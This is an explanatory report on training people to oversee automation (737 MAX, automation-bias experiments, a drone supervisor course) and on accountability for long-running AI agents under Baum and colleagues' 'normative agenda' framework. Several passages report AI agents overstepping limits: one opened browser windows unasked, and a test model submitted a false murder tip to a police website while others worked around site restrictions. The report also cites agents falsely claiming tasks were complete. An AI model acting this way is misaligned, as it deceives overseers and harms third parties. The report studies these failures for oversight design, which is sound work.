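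| Crew of the accident flight | Countered the nose-down movements with the switches on the control wheel | – |

In the exercise, each trainee gets a card listing only what one of these people could have known at the time. They write down what they would do and what they would tell the next person. The group then lays the cards in order and looks for places where one more sentence might have changed the outcome. An unfamiliar incident works better than a famous one, because people who know the ending tend to find the right decision obvious. The group should also include people who hold the different jobs. If a drone supervisor and the colleague who sets alert thresholds train together, each can find out what the other needs to be told.

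### Taking over and passing on control

The captain's log entry failed as a handover because he recorded what the displays had shown but left out what the aircraft had done and what had worked against it. Good displays can support a handover, but someone still has to enter the observations.

To practise, one trainee deals with a fault in the simulator and writes a note for the next shift. A second trainee then meets the same fault with only that note. The instructor judges the note by how well the second trainee copes, because a tidy note can still omit the one useful fact. The pair then swap roles and repeat the exercise with a different fault.

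Trainees need separate practice at taking over from a machine, with every alarm that the underlying fault would set off. They say aloud what the machine was doing just before it handed over, what it has stopped doing, and what will happen if nobody acts. The instructor can allow unlimited time in the first few runs, then shorten it towards the real limit.

### When to refuse or escalate

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Six months later, after a test flight, the same engineer raised a concern about MCAS activating repeatedly. Participants in a meeting concluded that no redesign was needed. The engineer was one of the Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf, but didn't take the concerns to the FAA.

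Speaking up was therefore not enough, and an escalation exercise should continue past the first reassuring answer. Suppose the supervisor learns at the start of a shift that the early wind alert no longer works. She calls her manager, played by an instructor, who says everyone else is flying with the same setting. The exercise tests whether she can say what she still doesn't know, ask for fewer drones or a lower wind limit in the meantime, and take the matter to someone with the authority to stop flights. The company has to give her that authority in real life, or a way to reach someone who has it. Otherwise the exercise will teach her to expect help that doesn't exist.

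### Practising with failures

A warning that a system may fail has much less effect than seeing it fail. The psychologist Dietrich Manzey and colleagues tested this in a simulated spacecraft, where an automated aid raised an alarm for faults in the life-support system, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. In an early experiment, trainees who had met false diagnoses during practice later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look for faults more often when it had raised no alarm.

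*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports the reverse experiment, with data from 23 engineering students. The experimenters told all of them that the diagnostic aid could fail. For about half, it also missed two of ten faults during practice. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled eleven faults correctly, missed two and gave a false diagnosis for the last one.

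| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute before a fault | 14 | 19 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

By the second missed alarm, the people who had only received a warning did nearly as well as those who had practiced. They had apparently learned from one failure on the job what the others had learned in practice. The benefit of the practice was that people were ready for the first failure, which matters most where that failure can kill someone.

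The practice did not carry over to a new kind of failure. People who had learned that the aid could miss a fault still trusted its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every automated function. This is sensible, but training can't include failures that nobody has thought of. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the exact percentages are imprecise, though the difference at the first missed alarm is large. The practice and the test also took place on the same day, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

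Practice with a machine that never fails may do harm. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. No group saw errors at the start, so the study can't show how much the ten correct cases contributed to the drop. But many product demonstrations also show only correct suggestions, and a hospital could easily add a few errors to its own.

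An earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results support the point about instructions, since four in five people who had only been warned overlooked the first missed alarm. The results also suggest that practice can reduce a particular error without eliminating it. An organisation should therefore have people practise with failures but not count on them to catch every fault.

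### Updates and fading skills

If practice protects people only against the kinds of failure they have met, an update that introduces a new kind leaves them unprepared. An update can also make what they already know wrong. In 2014 Boeing gave Southwest Airlines a presentation that described MCAS as operating near a stall, with only a small movement of the trim wheel, which turns as the stabiliser moves. Boeing redesigned MCAS two years later, and a pilot who had memorised the slides would then have been wrong about when it could act and how strongly.

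Retraining can be limited to the warnings, time limits and default actions that have changed, whether through new software or a new setting, as with the wind alert. People can practise these changes before their next shift.

Skills also fade when people seldom use them. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared aids with different degrees of automation and found that people who had used the most automated one had trouble returning to doing the task by hand. The article *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* raises the possibility that users don't notice the decline. If so, asking supervisors whether they feel ready is a poor way to decide when to train them.

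The NTSB notes that pilots have fewer opportunities to practise emergency skills than the skills of normal flying. Most overseers have the same problem, and it grows as the machine improves. A supervisor who takes over a drone only twice a year needs a simulator to get the practice that someone who takes over every day gets at work. The company should therefore schedule refresher sessions based on how long ago each person last used a skill, and test that skill without help from the automation.

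### What soldiers said about working with robots

People who may have to work with robots have their own view of what they need to learn. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a Dutch study in which eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion. Each imagined team had three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots that searched for victims or gathered intelligence. The soldiers returned a week later to discuss what mattered to them on such a mission.

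They didn't expect people and robots to work well together immediately. They wanted training in what the robots could do, but thought much of the learning would have to happen on the job and that briefings and debriefings would probably be very important. They felt less in control when they didn't know what a robot was doing out of sight. Some said that having control should not require them to approve many of the robot's activities, because that would add to their workload.

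Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that more control in advance could reduce the number of approvals. That would move part of the training to the briefing, where soldiers would practise setting limits for a robot they won't be able to see. They could then compare the robot's actions with those limits in the debriefing. The study recorded eight people's opinions about technology that the researchers expected to exist in about eight years, so it can't show that such training works. But the soldiers' worry about robots out of sight applies equally to a supervisor whose drones are 300 kilometres away.

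### Does training shift the blame to the operator?

Critics of operator training can point out that every course creates a record that someone learned what to do. If that person then fails, the organisation can blame them rather than the design. Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* that after the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing said the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure.

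The effect on the design was worse. Because Boeing assumed pilots would respond in time, it classed an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four grades of hazard. That grade did not require a backup such as a second sensor, so the design in effect relied on the pilots' expected skill instead.

The second crash shows that an instruction can do little against a design fault. In November 2018 the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the effects of a false sensor reading, with instructions to cut the electric power to the stabiliser and leave it off. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew cut the power, but the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling on the control column. The power later appears to have been restored, and the stabiliser moved again. The captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator.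 Practice might have helped him, but Boeing's eventual remedy included software changes. Boeing said that MCAS would now act only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never be too strong for pilots to override with the control column.

Withholding training doesn't protect operators. The 737 MAX pilots knew less about the plane because Boeing wanted to avoid training them, and they were still blamed. On the Lion Air flight before the one that crashed, one person who understood the problem probably saved everyone on board.

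The objection is therefore right about how organisations use training, but it doesn't justify teaching people less. Designers should not count an operator's response as a safeguard until ordinary trained operators have managed it under realistic conditions. If some fail, that is evidence against the design, and the organisation should record it as such before considering more training.

### How to tell whether trainees understand their role

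Pausing a simulation to question a supervisor tests her understanding of her role better than a multiple-choice test, which can show that she remembers the word "overseer". The instructor can ask what will happen in the next minute if she does nothing, whose settings led to the situation, and who needs to hear about it afterwards, then check her answers against the simulator's records.

Trainees should also be assessed on how thoroughly they check the automation. Researchers often measure complacency by whether people miss a failure or notice it too slowly, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. Bahner and colleagues also used a more informative measure, a verification score. They divided the number of relevant readings a person checked before accepting a diagnosis by the number needed to verify it. Over the first nine faults, people who later caught a false diagnosis averaged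 0.89, while those who followed it averaged 0.49.

But about a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. A high score shows only that a trainee looked at the readings, so the instructor must also ask the trainee what they meant. The test should include many cases where the machine is right and count needless interventions. Otherwise, a trainee could pass by distrusting everything.

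To test the course, a company could train half its supervisors now and the other half three months later. Just before the second group starts, both groups would face one failure that the course covers and one that it doesn't. Comparing the groups would show whether the training had lasted and whether it carried over to failures it didn't cover. The Berlin experiment could not show either of these over months.

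### A short course for the drone supervisor

The course below takes two days and is followed by short sessions at work. The supervisor, the colleague who sets the alerts and one of the manufacturer's engineers attend the first day together.

| When | Exercise | What she has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | Predict what a drone will do with a stuck wind sensor, a lost camera picture and an unsafe landing spot chosen by the software | She knows which alarms will stay silent and what happens if she does nothing |
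| Day 1, afternoon | Reconstruct the accident in the garden, with each person playing someone else's part | She can explain how the missing minute affected her ten seconds, and the colleague can explain whom to tell |
| Day 2, morning | Take over drone 7 with eleven others in the air and every alarm sounding, then write a note for the next shift | She chooses a safe spot, and another trainee can deal with the same fault from her note |
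| Day 2, afternoon | Start a shift with the early wind alert out of order and a manager who wants all twelve drones flying | She asks for a safer arrangement and goes to the safety manager when the first answer is no |
| One week later, then every three months | Half an hour in the simulator, with one familiar failure and one new one | She notices both, and leaves the drones alone when nothing is wrong |
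| After any change to her alerts, time limits or default actions | Ten minutes of practice before her next shift | She can say what changed and what she will do differently |

The three-month interval is a guess, and the company should shorten it if supervisors do much worse after three months than after one week. The instructor should also save some failures for the test, because a supervisor who has practised them all can pass from memory.

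## How can people stay responsible for AI agents that act for hours or days?

An AI agent pursues a goal by planning its own steps and carrying them out with tools such as an email account or a web browser. The drone supervisor is trained to respond to an alarm, but someone who uses an AI agent may never get one. The agent may work for hours without asking the user anything, and the user may find out what it did much later, or from somebody else.

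In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison describes a harmless case. He noticed a stray scrollbar in a program he was working on, gave a screenshot to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and told it to look for the cause in the outside code the program relied on. He then left to deal with something at home. When he came back a few minutes later, the agent was opening browser windows on his computer to investigate. He hadn't asked it to do this and couldn't tell how it was doing it. This is only one anecdote, but Willison is an expert, and he learned which tools the agent was using only because he happened to look at the screen.

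### Why approving every step and reviewing the totals both fall short

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of a research group leader whose AI agent manages her professional correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour.

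She could approve each action before it takes effect. At 40 items an hour and 30 seconds each, this would take 20 minutes of every hour, and 30 seconds is hardly enough to read a message and judge the reply. She might as well answer the mail herself if she took longer, and if she hurried, she would approve nearly everything, like the students who accepted most of the flawed AI suggestions when they only had to click.

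She could instead look at the totals every Friday. Suppose the agent has declined several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. Most of the refusals went to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She wouldn't see this in a count of declined meetings unless someone sorted it by who had asked, and by then the students would have gone a week without supervision. The agent might also have forwarded an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people who each had some reason to see it, and she can't take back those copies.

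Baum and colleagues explain the difficulty using the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of a supervisor's tasks: planning the work, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. Monitoring an agent closely removes the benefit of having one, and people are bad at monitoring for long periods anyway. Supervisors therefore have to put more of their effort into planning and instruction before the agent acts, and into learning afterwards.

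But she could let the agent handle most mail alone and require it to ask before it sends anyone a manuscript. Baum and colleagues include such conditions in their proposal, a detailed form of anticipatory oversight.

### What the agenda contains

Baum and colleagues call the person who delegates work to an agent the principal. Before the agent starts, the principal writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. The last column gives an invented first draft by the research leader.

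| Content | What it settles | The research leader's first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and which aim comes first in a conflict | "Answer routine mail within a day. Protect my time for the grant report." |
| Boundaries | Which actions, data and people are off limits | "You may decline meetings. Do not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group." |
| Considerations | Values and commitments for cases the rules don't settle | "Our collaborators should find me easy to reach." |
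| Conditions for escalation | When the agent must stop and ask, or hand over | "Ask me about complaints, and about anyone you can't identify." |

An agent's principal has to write down her distal reasons, such as her plans and commitments. A human secretary would need less of this in writing, because new secretaries pick up what matters from colleagues, and their manager can ask whether they see why something is important. An agent has no such background, and a conversation with it may not change how it behaves later.

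Her roles already give her duties. As a member of the institution she has to keep certain work confidential, and as a supervisor she owes her students time. These duties can conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. The agent may choose between them before she notices there is a choice to make.

Baum and colleagues want the agenda to state reasons as well as rules, since a new fact can change which rule makes sense. The research leader may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but not when the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. She could add this exception to the agenda, but others would soon come up. An agent given her reasons for declining requests is more likely to identify exceptions she didn't list.

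Writing an agenda for an agent counts as oversight only if changing the agenda changes the agent's behaviour. This depends partly on how the developer trained the agent and partly on limits that work regardless of how the agent tends to behave, such as blocking its access to certain files.

### One message through three phases

Each round of the agent's work has specification, action and inspection phases. In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student writes on Tuesday to ask for half an hour of someone's time before her thesis chapter is due on Thursday.

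The research leader completed the specification phase when she wrote her first draft. She left out her students because helping them seemed too obvious to mention. Baum and colleagues suggest that principals test a draft on simulated cases first. A few typical student messages might have exposed the omission.

In the action phase, the agent finds one free slot on Wednesday, which the leader has reserved for the grant report. The student is not an outside collaborator, she isn't complaining, and the agent knows who she is. It declines politely and offers a time the following week. All of this is consistent with the agenda, and the leader never sees the message.

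In Friday's inspection phase, the leader reads a summary that groups the week's decisions by requester. The agent declined 14 meetings, nine of them with students. She would never have agreed to this, and realises only now that she was relying on a commitment she hadn't written down. She adds two sentences: "My students come before the grant report unless it is due that day. Ask me before you decline a student who has a deadline that week." When another student writes the following Tuesday, the agent has to ask her before declining, but it still handles the rest of her mail without asking.

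The new rule helps the second student but not the first, who handed in her chapter without any advice. The inspection came no sooner for her than any other review would have. Baum and colleagues want conditions that detect a drift across many actions. A condition such as "ask me if most of your refusals go to one group of people" could have caught the pattern by Wednesday, but the leader would have had to think of it in advance.

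The agenda adds two things to an ordinary review: a standard to compare the agent's actions with, and a way for each correction to change what the agent does next. The tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant had no such way to change it for most of their term. Baum and colleagues expect inspections at several intervals, from checks during a session to a thorough revision when the principal's job changes. The interval could reasonably depend on how quickly a mistake becomes irreversible, so weekly inspections may be enough for meetings but not for manuscripts.

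### Owing an answer without being at fault

Suppose the first student asks why she got no help. Baum and colleagues say the research leader owes her an answer, even if the leader did nothing wrong.

Baum and colleagues begin with the duties of a role, such as a driver's duty to guard against collisions or a surgeon's duty to guard against harm to the patient. Someone who deploys an agent has to guard against the harms her own roles oblige her to prevent, by writing, checking and revising the agenda. Following the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, they argue that what people must answer for afterwards depends on what they had to guard against beforehand. The leader therefore has to explain whether the agenda suited her role and whether she inspected the results often enough. Whether she foresaw this particular refusal doesn't matter, since she gave up that kind of control when she delegated her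 mail.

To be answerable, in this sense, is to be someone from whom others can demand reasons. The leader has several possible replies:

- a justification: the refusals were right, given what else she had to do that week
- an excuse: the agenda was inadequate, but she could not reasonably have known
- a denial: the agent's refusal did not cause the harm
- an exemption: her role did not require her to guard against this harm
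- an apology, if none of the others is available

The leader can be blamed only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. Her excuse would be weak here, because any supervisor knows that students ask for help shortly before deadlines. The student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed her request, so the leader can't just say that the AI did it.

The case is harder when the principal made no mistake. For example, a confidential draft might leak through a kind of exchange nobody had seen before, even though the agenda was sound and the inspections were careful. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did. Nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable.

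Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's co-authors, replies that people also have an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. People who take precautions are already responding to the reasons against it. The leader had this chance every time she revised the agenda, so she is answerable for the leak. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, after strict offences in law, which people can commit without intent or negligence.

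Whether Kiener's reply succeeds depends on how broadly we describe the harm. The leader had many chances to guard against leaks of confidential work, but none to guard against a leak through this particular exchange. Baum and colleagues use her role to decide how to describe the harm, and her duty of confidentiality is broad enough to cover the leak. Many duties at work are vaguer, so people could argue about whether a harm was of the relevant type.

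Strict answerability also relaxes the usual knowledge condition for moral responsibility, since the leader is answerable even if she could not have foreseen this harm. That seems acceptable if she owes only an explanation, but it would be unfair to punish her on that basis.

In practice, people may not separate asking for an explanation from assigning blame, as the cheese factory staff's judgements of the operator suggest. If an organisation requires people to answer for everything their agents do, and treats each request for an explanation as an accusation, it will turn them into moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over.

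Baum and colleagues also argue that holding one more person responsible doesn't make the others less responsible. The leader and the company that supplied the agent can each owe the student a full account. The student then has several people to ask, and Baum and colleagues treat the order in which they should answer as a separate question of governance.

### Four failures and who answers for them

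When the process breaks down, Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures, and either the principal or the agent's provider answers for each.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example with a student's message | Who answers for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable for the principal's role | The leader wrote nothing about her students | The principal |
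| Translation | The system does not turn the agenda into a form the agent can use | She wrote that students come first unless the report is due that day, but the software stored a fixed ranking with the report on top | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent does not act in line with the agenda | The agent had a usable instruction to ask before declining a student, and declined anyway | The provider |
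| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's actions with the agenda | The leader skipped her Friday review, or the system gave her thousands of unreadable log entries | The principal if she skipped it, the provider if the records were unusable |

The last column concerns who failed. The leader may still owe the student an explanation when the provider caused the problem.

These failures can be difficult to tell apart. If the leader wrote "give students reasonable priority" and the agent turned a student away, she may suspect the software while the provider blames her wording. Settling this would require comparing what she wrote, what the system stored and what the agent did. The provider is likely to control much of that evidence and has an interest in the result, so before deploying an agent, a principal should make sure she will have access to the records.

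A leader should also check more than her agent's own reports. Baum and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study in which Shapira and colleagues tested agents in live use and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported completing a task when the system's state showed they hadn't. A leader who reads only the agent's Friday summary would miss a false report like this, but she could find it by comparing a few entries with her calendar and sent mail.

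Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the technology. The principal must be able to express her agenda as reasons, people must be able to check the agent's actions against it, and revisions must take effect reliably before the next inspection. They find the evidence on current agents sobering, and conclude that if an agent can't meet the requirements, organisations should postpone high-risk uses instead of lowering the standard. This is demanding, but it follows from their view of the principal's duty, because nobody can guard against harm by writing instructions for a system that may not follow them.

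For high-risk agents, this division of duties resembles the one between providers and deployers in the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website where the public can send in information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model's task was to think up example tasks on randomly selected webpages, including this one, and perform them. The model wrote that it might know something about the case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description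 in the area", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields empty.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 18 July | Anthropic set up a test in which a model would act on live webpages |
| 18 July | The model submitted the tip, which ended up as spam in the website's records and never reached the police |
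| From July | Anthropic reviewed its models' activity and found unintended actions |
| 7 October | Anthropic told the police, who had known nothing about the tip and then found it in the records |
| 9 October | Anthropic published its report, and the police confirmed the incident |

Anthropic told the police 81 days after the model submitted the tip, based on the date in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Delays in noticing a problem and delays in reporting it need different remedies. More frequent inspections shorten the first, and a fixed deadline for telling the people affected shortens the second.

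Anthropic provided the model and was also, in Baum's terms, the principal, since it chose the task and the conditions. The effect appeared in the records of an organisation that had no part in the test. This is a clear case of extended responsibility. The people who designed the test may never have heard of the website, and the police could not have known that a machine had written the tip.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts incidents into four categories, one of which is the model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Fortune reported that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The false tip seems somewhat different, because the test required the model to invent a task and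 carry it out. This was a failure of specification if the instructions allowed the model to send forms to real organisations, and a failure of compliance if they prohibited it. Anthropic is responsible in both cases, but it would need to fix different things.

Someone watching the model open a page and type into a form would have seen nothing unusual for a web agent. The harm depended on whose form it was and on the tip being false. A rule requiring the model to stop before submitting anything to a real organisation would have prevented the harm if the model obeyed, while using copies of webpages would have prevented it either way.

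*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This remedy does not depend on the model following instructions. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) adds that the restriction will last until the company is confident that it can control its agents. Meanwhile, its tests reveal less about how the models behave on the real web, where customers use them. Anthropic also said that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

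Anthropic gave the kind of answer that Baum and colleagues call for, although late, by publishing the report and notifying each government agency involved. The police could demand more because they now knew what had happened. The family of the person who was killed deserves an explanation at least as much, but people can only ask about an incident if someone tells them about it.

### Does luck decide who has to answer?

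Anthropic judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia tip had little impact partly because it ended up as spam. If it had reached detectives, they might have spent days looking for a person who didn't exist, and the same test would now look reckless. Philosophers call it moral luck when people judge someone differently because of things that person did not control.

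Baum and colleagues accept that anticipatory oversight only moves such luck to an earlier point, because principals are lucky or unlucky in whether their agenda covers the cases that come up. Critics could then mistake bad luck for a bad agenda. Baum and colleagues reply that the principal is answerable however things turn out, and that luck affects only which answer she can give. The difference between a justification and an excuse makes it possible to tell a careless omission from one that nobody could have avoided. They add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it.

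This works in principle, but less well in a workplace. Another research leader might write the same agenda in a term when none of her students has a deadline, and nobody would ask her to explain it. After harm occurs, the sentence missing from the agenda also looks obvious, so an honest excuse is hard to believe. An organisation can reduce both problems by judging agendas on what their authors knew at the time and investigating near misses as thoroughly as accidents.

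### Can an agenda create an illusion of control?

An organisation could write an agenda and file an inspection report every week without ever influencing what the agent does. The documents would look like meaningful human control and might satisfy a regulator. Baum and colleagues call this oversight theatre and take the danger seriously.

They answer that their account makes the pretence easier to recognise, because an agenda that gives reasons differs from a checklist, and checking patterns of behaviour against that agenda differs from storing logs. The principal also remains answerable even if she has completed all the paperwork. They concede that none of this makes an organisation immune to the pretence.

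That concession matters because someone has to recognise the problem. A principal who treats oversight as a formality is unlikely to notice it, and an auditor can't tell from a well-written agenda whether the agent follows it. The auditor could learn more by changing one line of the agenda in a trial run and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. The auditor could then add a few deliberate violations to the records and see whether the principal finds them.

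This oversight also takes time, and people use agents to save time. Baum and colleagues say that employers must treat the hours for inspection and revision as non-negotiable. They expect the arrangement to fail if one person has to manage it without support. If the research leader's Friday review takes as long as handling her mail used to, she will stop reviewing or stop using the agent.

Baum and colleagues analyze responsibility only for a single principal with one or more agents. They do not yet cover several people who share the oversight of an agent, or agents that negotiate with one another. If the doctoral student had also had an agent, it might have asked the leader's agent for a meeting and accepted the refusal on her behalf. Two agendas would then have produced the result, and neither woman would have seen the exchange.
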